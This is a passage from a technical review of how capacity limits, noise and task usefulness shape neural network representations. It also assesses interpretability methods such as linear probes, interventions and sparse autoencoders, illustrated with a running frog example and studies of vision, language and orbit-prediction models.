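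The shared patterns need not be natural properties. A model generalizes in this sense when what it has learned also helps it predict new text from the same source. The frog that recognizes good pools by the color of their algae also generalizes, as long as it stays on one stretch of coast.

### Easy features and rare cases

When two features are equally useful, a network often learns the easier one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on data in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The networks mostly came to represent only one, which tended to be the one a linear decoder could read more easily before training. Similarly, a frog would rely on algae color instead of salinity if its eyes detected color more directly than its skin detected salt. Ease of learning can decide which feature a network learns when usefulness,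 frequency and naturalness are equal.

Hermann and Lampinen's result concerns what training finds first, and does not show that a tighter limit strengthens this preference. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, come closer to testing the effect of a limit. They gave small networks ten classes of random patterns, in which the members of each class shared a block of active inputs that served as a shortcut to the right answer. In a typical network, about 18 neurons responded selectively to a single class. When the researchers used *dropout*, a common form of noise, to silence a random 90% of the hidden neurons at each training step, the average number of selective neurons rose to 74.

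Gale and colleagues found that these neurons disappeared when the shared block became unreliable, so the neurons seem to depend on something the members of a class have in common. They also found more of these neurons when each class had fewer examples, and note that irrelevant similarities are more likely in small classes. If every photograph of a tank included blue sky, a neuron that responded to blue sky would look just as selective as one that responded to tanks. Noise can therefore lead a network to depend on whatever is consistent in its data, even when it is consistent by accident.

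Narrow layers encourage superposition, in which features share neurons, whereas noise requires a network to use some of its capacity for redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that if dropout silences a fifth of the neurons in each of five layers, a code without redundancy keeps only a third of its capacity by the end, while a code that spreads the same information over extra neurons can keep 80%. In their experiments, networks trained with more dropout developed more redundant codes, which leaves less room for additional features.

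*Pruning* reduces capacity after training by removing weights. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that networks could lose a large share of their weights with little change in overall accuracy. Pruning disproportionately hurt performance on a small set of images, many of them rare or atypical. We would expect this from the rule of Scherlis and colleagues, because a feature that helps with few images reduces the average loss very little. But an unusual cow is as much a cow as a typical one, so a network that stops recognizing unusual cows matches the natural category less closely.

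Gu and colleagues' language models show the same tendency without pruning. When trained on a fixed mixture of biographies and web text, models below a certain size stored almost no biographies, while those above it answered more than 60% of questions about them correctly. The smaller models used their capacity for the web text instead of keeping a coarser version of every fact.

### When networks keep irrelevant stimuli

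In most of these experiments, the features that networks dropped were rare. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues studied properties that were present on every trial but differed in relevance. Each trial began with one of two colors. A square or a diamond then appeared, drawn with thick or thin lines. Reward depended on the combination of color and shape. For example, blue with a square and green with a diamond might earn a reward, while the other two pairings would not. Line width never mattered. Color mattered only once the shape had appeared, so a network could ignore it until then.

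The researchers trained recurrent networks of 50 neurons with five levels of noise and five levels of a penalty on neural activity, which represented the energy neurons use. They then tested whether a linear decoder could read each property from the networks' activity.

| Noise and energy penalty | Early color | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Kept | Kept |
| High noise, low penalty | Kept | Mostly dropped |
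| Low noise, high penalty | Kept | Mostly dropped |
| Both medium | Weak | Mostly dropped |

Networks in all four rows performed the task well. A network with little noise and a small penalty on activity gains almost nothing by removing a useless signal, so it still represents width. When the penalty is large, representing width wastes energy. When noise is high, protecting the relevant signal matters more. Early color was never harder to decode than width, probably because the network needs color later and cannot simply block it at the input. Decoding of either property never fell entirely to chance, even under the strictest settings, so "dropped" here means weakly represented.

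Usefulness explains why the networks suppressed only width, but only when the limits were tight enough. Naturalness and frequency don't explain it, because width is as real as shape and was visible just as often. At very high energy penalties, the networks even lost much of the information about color and shape, while whether the combination would earn a reward was still clear from their activity. A category that groups a blue square with a green diamond but not with a blue diamond is useful in the same way as the frog's category of bad pools. As the limit tightened, these networks moved from representing natural properties toward representing a category that made sense only for the task.

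The features a network keeps also depend on its initial connections. When Stroud and colleagues gave networks strong random input connections before training, width and early color remained easy to decode afterward. When the connections started at zero, the trained networks hardly represented width. An irrelevant feature in a trained network may therefore be left over from its initial state rather than learned because it was useful.

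The researchers compared the networks with recordings of 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, starting from the animals' first session with the task. As the monkeys learned, the reward combination became easier to decode from their neurons. Width and early color became harder to decode, although the animals saw thick and thin shapes throughout. The networks with medium noise and a medium energy penalty changed in the most similar way. The journal's assessment was that the evidence for the same mechanisms operating in monkeys and networks is incomplete.

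## How interpretability methods find features, and how their own limits shape them

Stroud and colleagues used a linear decoder to find out which properties their networks kept. It could read line width from some networks that had no use for line width, so reading a property from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four things that researchers may mean when they say that activity inside a brain or network represents something:

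- The activity carries information about that thing.
- The information is relevant to the agent's goals.
- The information is in a format that later stages could easily read.
- Later stages do read it, so changing the activity changes what the agent does.

Any of these can hold without the next. Signals from the retina carry enough information to identify an object, which is useful, but extracting that information takes a lot of further processing. A rat in a maze may have an easily readable record of the walls' texture that doesn't help it find food, though the same record would become useful if the rat had to climb out.

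### Probes

A researcher trains a probe on a network's activity, labeled with the variable of interest, then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. If a linear probe is accurate, the network holds the information in a format that a later layer could probably use. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the information in another format.

Suppose one neuron in the frog fires faster in saltier water, with a different rate for each of the eight pools, so its rate identifies the pool. A linear probe on a single neuron can only choose a cutoff. It can sort all eight pools correctly into low and high salinity, but at most six into good and bad, because the good pools lie in the middle of the scale. If the neuron instead fires only in good pools, the probe gets all eight right for good and bad but only four for low and high, no better than guessing. Testing both labels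 distinguishes the two neurons. A researcher who tested only "good or bad" might conclude from a score of 75% that the first neuron partly represents the quality of a pool.

### Interventions

Researchers intervene on a network by changing a pattern of activity while it is running and measuring the effect on its output. Baker and colleagues describe the classic case from neuroscience. Many parts of a monkey's visual system carry information about which way a field of dots is moving, but researchers say area MT represents the direction because altering its activity changes the monkey's judgment.

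In language models, researchers can remove a pattern, replace it with the pattern from another input, or strengthen it. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes how Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude. The model then talked only about the bridge, and even identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod notes that a visible effect usually requires pushing the feature beyond its normal range, which often breaks the model. Removing a feature at the strength it already has gives better evidence of what it does in ordinary use.

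An intervention can show that a network uses a signal without showing what the signal represents. If a biologist silences a nerve and the frog stops laying eggs, the nerve may have signaled a good pool, or it may have signaled salt, in which case the frog now treats every pool as rainwater. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute what a real frog's bug detector represents, although they have long known which brain region controls how the frog catches prey. Changing the stimuli can narrow the options. In some studies, frogs hunted cardboard cutouts that had only the general shape and movement of a worm, which suggests that frogs don't use any other property of worms to detect prey. This inference fails if frogs process such unnatural stimuli differently from real prey.

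### A second learner with its own limits

Probes and interventions both require someone to decide what to test. A *sparse autoencoder* produces candidate features without anyone specifying them in advance. It is a second network that expresses the activity of one layer of a model as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction, and because of superposition the dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. The method resembles Olshausen and Field's sparse coding but adds an encoder that computes the active entries in one step.

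Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training minimizes on average over all inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is its reconstruction, and zⱼ ≥ 0 is the activity of entry j. As in sparse coding, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes active entries. Without the penalty, a network with such a wide middle layer could copy its input. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active entries for each input.

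The loss combines an error term with a penalty for detail, as in rate-distortion theory. A sparse autoencoder is therefore also a capacity-limited learner, with a fixed number of entries and limited activity. It is trained without information about how the model uses a feature, so either limit can hide features that matter. Suppose a feature has strength s and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. The best activity z for its entry minimizes (s − z)² + λz, which gives z = s − λ/2. If s is below λ/2, the entry stays at zero, even if the model's answer depends on that feature.

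An autoencoder's limited number of entries favors common features. Leaving out a feature raises the average error by the feature's frequency times the square of its strength. A feature with strength 2 that appears in one input in 100 adds 0.04, while a feature with strength 10 that appears in one in 10,000 adds only 0.01. An autoencoder with one entry left would use it for the first feature.

Korznikov and colleagues measured this bias with artificial data. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The autoencoders had the correct sparsity and 3,200 entries, enough for every feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the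 recovered features were the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three still recovered almost none, so uneven frequency was not the only problem.

Training data also affects what a sparse autoencoder learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared training on a random sample of a model's activity with training on a sample chosen to be as varied as possible. The random sample, which preserves how often patterns occur, led to better reconstructions. In 79% of comparisons, the varied sample led to entries that were easier to describe, as measured by whether a description predicted when the entry would be active.

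Even the angles between entries depend partly on the autoencoder's design. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures interference between two entries by multiplying their overlap by how often both are active and by the average product of their activities when they are. Entries that overlap but are never active together therefore don't interfere. In the simplest autoencoders, where the encoder and decoder share their weights, training pushes entries that are active together toward perpendicular directions but has no such effect on other pairs. Autoencoders with separate encoder weights can tolerate more overlap. Perpendicular entries are thus weak evidence that the model itself separates the two features.

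### How a general feature goes missing

The sparsity budget can also change when an entry is active. Suppose part of the frog's brain has a direction *a* for salty water, active in pools 3 to 8, and a perpendicular direction *b* for brine, active only in pools 7 and 8. Both have strength 1. A dictionary with entries *a* and *b* would describe this activity correctly, but so would one with *a* and a combined entry *c*, which points halfway between *a* and *b*. The table shows the total activity each dictionary needs to reconstruct the original perfectly.

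| Pools | Brain activity | Entries *a* and *b* | Entries *a* and *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 3–6 | *a* | 1 | 1 |
| 7–8 | *a* + *b* | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.85 |

The second dictionary has a lower loss, so training favors it. Its entry for salty water is inactive in brine, because *c* covers that case by itself. Researchers call this *absorption*. The salty-water entry is active only in pools 3 to 6, exactly the pools where the frog's eggs do well. Anyone who saw only the dictionary would think they had found a detector for good pools, even though the brain had represented salt.

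*C²R* (2026) proves for a similar two-entry case that both the activity penalty and the TopK rule favor absorption when the reconstructions are equally good. Under TopK, absorption helps because brine then takes up one active entry instead of two. Absorption works here because brine is always salty. If *b* could occur without *a*, the second dictionary would have to subtract *a* from *c*, which is impossible because activities can't be negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) identifies a related condition for stable recovery, that turning one feature off must leave the range of the others unchanged. General and specific features violate this condition, since turning off "salty" also rules out "brine".

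The same thing happens in language models. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied entries that respond to the first letter of a word. An entry for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate entry for that word. This absorption was more common in autoencoders with more entries or stricter sparsity limits.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for general and specific entries in six types of autoencoder trained on the activity of image models. They linked two entries if one was usually active whenever the other was. For the image model CLIP, a standard TopK autoencoder had 2,120 entries in a hierarchy, but only 80 were at the third level or deeper. An autoencoder trained with several sparsity budgets at once had 1,147 at that depth. Another had a built-in two-level hierarchy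 of 6,137 entries, but its lower entries were almost never more specific than the ones above them. The researchers also found a softer form of absorption, in which the general entry stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger.

One of the hierarchies grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under a single entry. Grandien and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training on matching images to captions, where "pool" can refer to all three. The category was useful for matching captions, although a billiard table has little in common with a pond. This odd grouping appears to come from the model being studied, whereas absorption comes from the autoencoder.

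### Whether another autoencoder finds the same features

If a dictionary listed the features that a model really has, training a second autoencoder on the same model should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on identical text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other and counted the two as the same feature if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 is the same direction, 0 is perpendicular). Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

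Agreement between dictionaries fell as they grew larger but rose with longer training. The entries that were active most often tended to appear in every dictionary, and the rarest tended to appear in only one, but many unshared entries were active more often than the average shared one. Some unshared entries had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

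Two dictionaries can also differ because they use different directions to span the same space. On a map, for example, distances north and east specify any position, but so do distances northeast and northwest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this explanation on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time a new autoencoder was trained, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The directions covering the plane still spanned a similar space from one run to the next. If a network stored salinity and depth in such a plane, one autoencoder might return those two properties and another might return two mixtures of them.

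An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity accurately before its features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of the features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million, 29% did.

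Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this instability is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They assume that a model builds its activity for each input by adding together a few "atoms" from a very large set. They then prove that a dictionary with m entries, trained well and with the right sparsity, will recover any atom whose frequency is at least

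C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. If the left-out atoms had a combined frequency of 0.002 and C were 5, the guarantee would cover every atom that appears in at least 1% of inputs. Larger dictionaries leave out less, so they should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The proof requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, although a version of it also covers general and specific features.

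Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that convert text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, usually produced no shared directions and never more than 15%.

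The theory also predicts that general features lost to absorption should return in large enough dictionaries. An entry for the prefix "a" did get worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active entries per input as the largest one, so too strict a limit on active entries seems to have caused it. Small dictionaries also merged features that larger ones separated. One entry in a dictionary of 4,096 looked like a category of unlike things because it responded both to mathematical transforms and to the Transformers film characters. The largest dictionary had separate entries for them.

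These results are good evidence that some features belong to the model and not just to the autoencoder, but they don't show that the atoms are natural properties. The theory would allow "pool", covering both ponds and billiard tables, to be an atom. The order in which atoms appear depends on how often they occur in the autoencoder's training text, so a small dictionary will make a model seem to represent mainly what is common.

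### Comparisons with random directions

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activity, how easily people or language models can describe its entries, whether single entries predict known concepts, and whether editing entries changes facts as intended. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder would do on these tests if it had learned very little. In one version, they fixed every dictionary direction at random and trained only the encoder. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

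The second version nearly matched normal autoencoders. It scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on predicting concepts from a single entry, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing. Its reconstructions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. Fully random directions explained only 58% and were somewhat worse at editing, but in one comparison they predicted concepts equally well. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

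The limit of 0.8 still leaves room for learning. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these dictionaries could have learned a lot. The fully random version is a cleaner test, and it shows that predicting concepts from single entries is weak evidence of a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

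### Whether the model uses the entries

Describing an entry by the text that activates it shows when the entry is active, but researchers have to remove the entry to find out what it does. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose entries for single words because removing one has a clear expected effect, which is to lower the score the model gives that word as its next output. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models, removing the word's entry lowered that score significantly more than removing comparable entries did.

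Most of these effects were small. Removing an entry changed the score by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases for numbers and digits, but in only 13% for ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the entries. How necessary a feature appears also depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the model's activity. In the same model, Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family of autoencoders and in 18 of 25 with another. After removal, the word kept roughly its previous rank for 91% of entries in the first family and 68% in the second.

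Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights instead of example text to calculate which output words each entry would promote. About a quarter of the entries in two Gemma models promoted a coherent set, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". They then removed coherent entries from the larger Gemma model and from Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how much the score of each entry's top word changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other entries of similar strength. These effects are larger than those Cho and colleagues found, at least partly because Liu and Deng tested each entry on the text that activated it most, while Cho and colleagues averaged over all the places where an entry was active. The other three quarters of the entries may still affect the model's behavior,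 for example by directing its attention, but a list of words would not describe what they do.

### Simple features take up more room

Even a perfect dictionary would reflect a bias in the model. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Simple features accounted for more of the networks' activity than complex ones, even when the networks had learned both equally well. Features that were common in the data or learned early also accounted for more of the activity.

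*Representation biases* (2025) examines the causes. Networks usually learn simple features first, and when researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap between them narrowed but didn't close. Part of the remaining gap may come from the number of ways to represent a feature. The natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, but a nonlinear feature can have several that aren't. The paper also cites similar biases in larger models trained on more realistic data.

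Many interpretability methods mainly detect whatever varies most in a network's activity. Suppose a network uses two yes-or-no features equally, and each is present half the time. The simple one shifts the network's activity by 3 units and the complex one by 1. Variance grows with the square of the shift, so the simple feature accounts for 90% of the variance from the two. A sparse autoencoder with room for only one of them would learn the simple one. Methods that compare two networks by how similarly they respond to the same inputs would also mostly measure whether both networks have the simple feature.

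The bias can favor natural properties over useful categories. In Stroud and colleagues' task, color is a simple feature, while the rewarded category depends on a combination of color and shape. For the frog, good pools are also a more complex category than salty pools, because defining them takes two cutoffs instead of one. A method that ranks features by variance could therefore make a network seem to represent mainly natural properties when it relies just as much on a useful category.

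### Four ways to separate the candidates

The table gives four experimental designs for which use, natural properties and frequency predict different results, using networks trained on the frog's pools.

| Design | If features follow use | If they follow natural properties | If they follow frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross good and bad with low and high salinity | Good and bad pools are separate | Low and high salinities are separate | No preference when all pools are equally common |
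| Keep the pools and change the payoffs | Features change | Features stay the same | Features stay the same |
| Add tasks at the same capacity | Features follow whatever the tasks share | Features follow salinity whatever the tasks are | Features stay the same |
| Reduce capacity with the same tasks | Useless distinctions go first | A coarse version of salinity remains | Distinctions among rare pools go first |

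The first design is necessary because useful categories and natural properties are usually correlated. If half the pools were good, and 90% of the good ones were fresh and 90% of the bad ones were salty, a feature that tracked only salinity would match the label "good or bad" 90% of the time. The eight pools avoid this problem because two of them have each combination of quality and salinity. An experimenter could probe for both properties, then alter the activity for one at a time and see which alteration changes the network's choice of pool. To test the effect of frequency, the experimenter would have to make one kind of pool more common while keeping the payoffs the same.

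Schaffner and colleagues used the second design when they changed how people earned money for judging the same striped patches. Features that survive a change in payoffs are not necessarily natural. A network with spare capacity can keep the features in its early layers and retrain only the later layers that use them, so the capacity limit has to be tight enough that keeping the old features would reduce reward. Features may also survive because the network learned them first. Training other networks on the new payoffs from the start would control for this.

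In the third design, the choice of tasks matters. Berke and colleagues varied the number of tasks at a fixed capacity, but the payoffs in every task changed smoothly along the same scale. A fairer test would add a second set of tasks whose payoffs change smoothly along a shuffled order of the pools. If networks represent the order of salinity only when trained on the first set, the tasks explain that representation. If they represent it when trained on either set, salinity has some other advantage, perhaps because it is easy to compute from the input.

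In the fourth design, the networks should start with small weights, because Stroud and colleagues found that strong random connections can leave useless features in place after training. The sparse autoencoder should have the same number of dictionary entries and the same sparsity budget at every network capacity. If the autoencoder shrank along with the network, rare features could disappear from the dictionary while the network still had them. When a feature is missing from the dictionary, a probe can check whether the network has lost it too.

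## What trained vision, language and physics models have been found to represent

Researchers can retrain a small network many times while changing only the payoffs or the mix of inputs. Retraining larger models this way is expensive, so most studies compare existing models with something else, such as human categories, human errors or other models. A match is then harder to interpret, because any of usefulness, frequency and natural properties could have produced it.

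### Word categories in people and language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the categories of more than 40 language models with those of people. The human categories come from three 1970s psychology studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers sorted these embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard method that keeps the members of each cluster close together. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

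Every model scored above chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size mattered little in English. BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn only from which words appear near each other, did about as well as modern language models.

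A learner can therefore recover much of these categories from how often words occur together, without being rewarded for using them. This supports the frequency explanation, but people wrote the text, and their word choices reflect both what things are like and what people do with them, so the match doesn't show whether "furniture" is a natural category or only a useful one.

Models and people agreed much less about how typical each member is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For the models, typicality was measured by how close a member's embedding was to the embedding of the category's name. The correlation with human judgments was below 0.2 for most models, although BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best generally matched human typicality judgments less well than the input embeddings did.

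To compare compression, Shani and colleagues gave each set of categories a score:

L = I(X;C) + β × spread

The first term is the rate, the number of bits the category C gives about the item X. For 48 items in eight equal groups, it is 3 bits. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the center of its category. The researchers set β to 1. A lower score means a better trade-off between few bits and compact categories. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help them reason flexibly.

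This comparison favors the models because it measures spread in their own embeddings, and k-means picks clusters that make this spread small. Any other set of categories would probably have scored worse. The frog's two one-bit codes show how the score depends on the scale. Measured by spread in salinity, "low or high" scores 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 and "good or bad" scores 1 + 5.25 = 6.25. Measured by spread in surviving eggs, "good or bad" scores 1.25 and "low or high" scores 3.5. Each code scores lower, and so looks more efficient, on its own scale. The result shows that human categories don't follow distances inside the models, but it doesn't show that people compress less.

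The researchers also translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. In these languages, larger models matched human categories better than smaller ones did, which the researchers attribute to the models having seen less training text in them. Gu and colleagues found something similar with invented biographies: smaller models learned the facts only if the biographies made up a larger share of the training text. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models, because this kind of research requires access to a model's internal activity.

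### Errors on damaged images

*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people's mistakes with those of 18 image networks. Both sorted pictures into 16 categories after the pictures were damaged in one of 12 ways, such as blur, noise or reduced contrast, at increasing strengths. The human data came from two earlier collections of more than 80,000 trials each.

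The researchers counted how often each category was mistaken for each of the others. They then inferred a penalty for every confusion, assuming that a learner with limited capacity makes heavily penalized mistakes less often. From these penalties they calculated a rate-distortion curve for each person or network, and described its shape with two main numbers. The slope, β, is the amount of information needed to reduce errors by a given amount. The curvature, κ, measures how abruptly the slope changes along the curve.

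Suppose one system needs 0.2 bits to lower its average error from 0.4 to 0.3, and 0.25 more bits to lower it to 0.2. A second system needs 0.3 bits and then 1 more bit for the same two steps. If we plot bits against error, the second system's curve is steeper and bends more. Caglar and colleagues call such a system brittle, because it stays accurate up to some level of damage and then fails suddenly.

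People had gentle slopes and little curvature. Across 73 matched conditions, most families of networks had steeper slopes than people and typically 1.3 to 2.2 times as much curvature. Networks that recognize objects from small patches of an image had about 29 times as much. Vision transformers were an exception, with curvature close to the human level. Accuracy doesn't explain these differences, because CLIP was about as accurate as people but its curve was steeper and more sharply bent.

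The "same principle" in the title is that rate-distortion theory described the errors of every group well, with typical mismatches of 0.01 to 0.03 in the predicted rates of confusion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers inferred separate costs for each system. The formula for the best code can be solved for the distortion:

d(x,t) = −(1/β) log[p(t|x)/p(t)]

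For any table of confusions without zeros, we can therefore find penalties for errors that would make it the best possible code. The fitting method favored some penalties over others in advance, so a good fit wasn't guaranteed, but the theory still left a lot of freedom in choosing them. This freedom also explains how people and networks can follow the same principle and make different mistakes, as two frogs do when one sorts the pools by salinity and the other by egg survival.

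Changing the training images changed the curves. Versions of one network, ResNet-50, came closer to the human slope and curvature after training on distorted images, but they were less accurate than people. Those that had learned to handle one or more kinds of noise were more accurate than people, and their curvature fell below the human level. All the versions had to name the same 16 categories, which suggests that the mix of inputs contributed to the differences. Caglar and colleagues also found that the inferred costs correlated with distances between categories inside the networks. But β and κ describe only how a system trades information for errors, so they cannot show whether it recognizes a car by a natural property or by a useful shortcut.

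### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler showed in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's applies to other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

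According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers briefly retrained the transformer to output this force, then used software to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass but not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

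In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer on 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer often treated very different states alike and similar ones differently. If it had organized its knowledge around mass, position and velocity, it should have generalized in similar ways for similar states. The researchers conclude that it had learned shortcuts for particular tasks.

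The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so positions reveal very little about it. The network only predicted positions, so it had no reason to represent the mass, just as a frog whose tasks all concern salinity has no reason to represent pool depth. It also had hardly any way to work the mass out. This may explain part of its failure on the force test.

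The researchers' results for the board game Othello are clearer evidence that networks represent categories useful for their training task. They trained five types of network to predict the next move from the moves so far. Different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and such boards form a useful category for this task. The networks tended to treat these boards alike when they learned new tasks. When the researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often placed some pieces wrongly but still got the set of legal moves right.

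### How memory length selects Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring bins were as unrelated as any others, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. A linear probe of the trained network's tokens accounted for only 86% of the variation in position. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate the force.

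Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions each network received, and used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate share of variation that the probes explained.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
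|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

The reason is that two positions are enough to predict the next one only if the network also knows the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

In these simulations, a planet at distance 1 from its sun has an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. Without the acceleration term, the prediction would be off by about 0.04 at each step. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force, whereas one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Fitting the curve also gave more accurate predictions far ahead.

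The capacity limit determined which property the network represented most precisely. Both properties are real features of the orbits, and each network best represented the one most useful for prediction within its limit. The network with the tight limit best represented the more widely applicable property, as Dittrich and Kinne would expect, but this was because the experimenters chose a limit that matches the form of Newton's law. The simulations were also simpler than Vafa and colleagues' data. Each sun had one planet and all suns had the same mass, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass.

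*The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) also questions whether retraining a network shows what it had learned. Retraining changes the network's weights, so a bad force law afterward could reflect damage from the retraining. A probe avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared "statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things; here, the shadows are images and text. The proposal resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but rests mainly on measurements of existing networks. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence.

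The first is that networks are learning more and more tasks, and fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. This is plausible, but which representation remains depends on where the tasks come from, as it did for the frog that hunted larvae in shuffled pools.

The second reason is that a network with more capacity is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, and to find it in training. Two frogs with different needs may use different one-bit codes, but once they have three bits, both will separate all eight pools if each has enough tasks to make every difference matter. This is a reason to expect representations to converge as capacity limits loosen, but it has little bearing on learners whose limits stay tight.

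A third possible reason networks develop similar representations is that they tend to find simple solutions, a tendency Huh and colleagues expect to be stronger in larger networks. However, what counts as simple depends partly on the network's design, much as "green" is simpler than "grue" only in a language that starts with "green". Networks of similar design could therefore develop similar representations because they are biased toward the same solutions.

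Huh and colleagues acknowledge that specialized systems may use shortcuts detached from reality, especially if energy or computing power is scarce. Vafidis and colleagues reply that scarce energy could instead help networks converge by removing activity that no task needs, as long as the tasks together cover all the latent factors. Stroud and colleagues' networks, which were trained on only one task, show why this condition matters.

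The mathematical argument for the hypothesis concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In an ideal case, the similarity between the representations of observations a and b becomes

log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant

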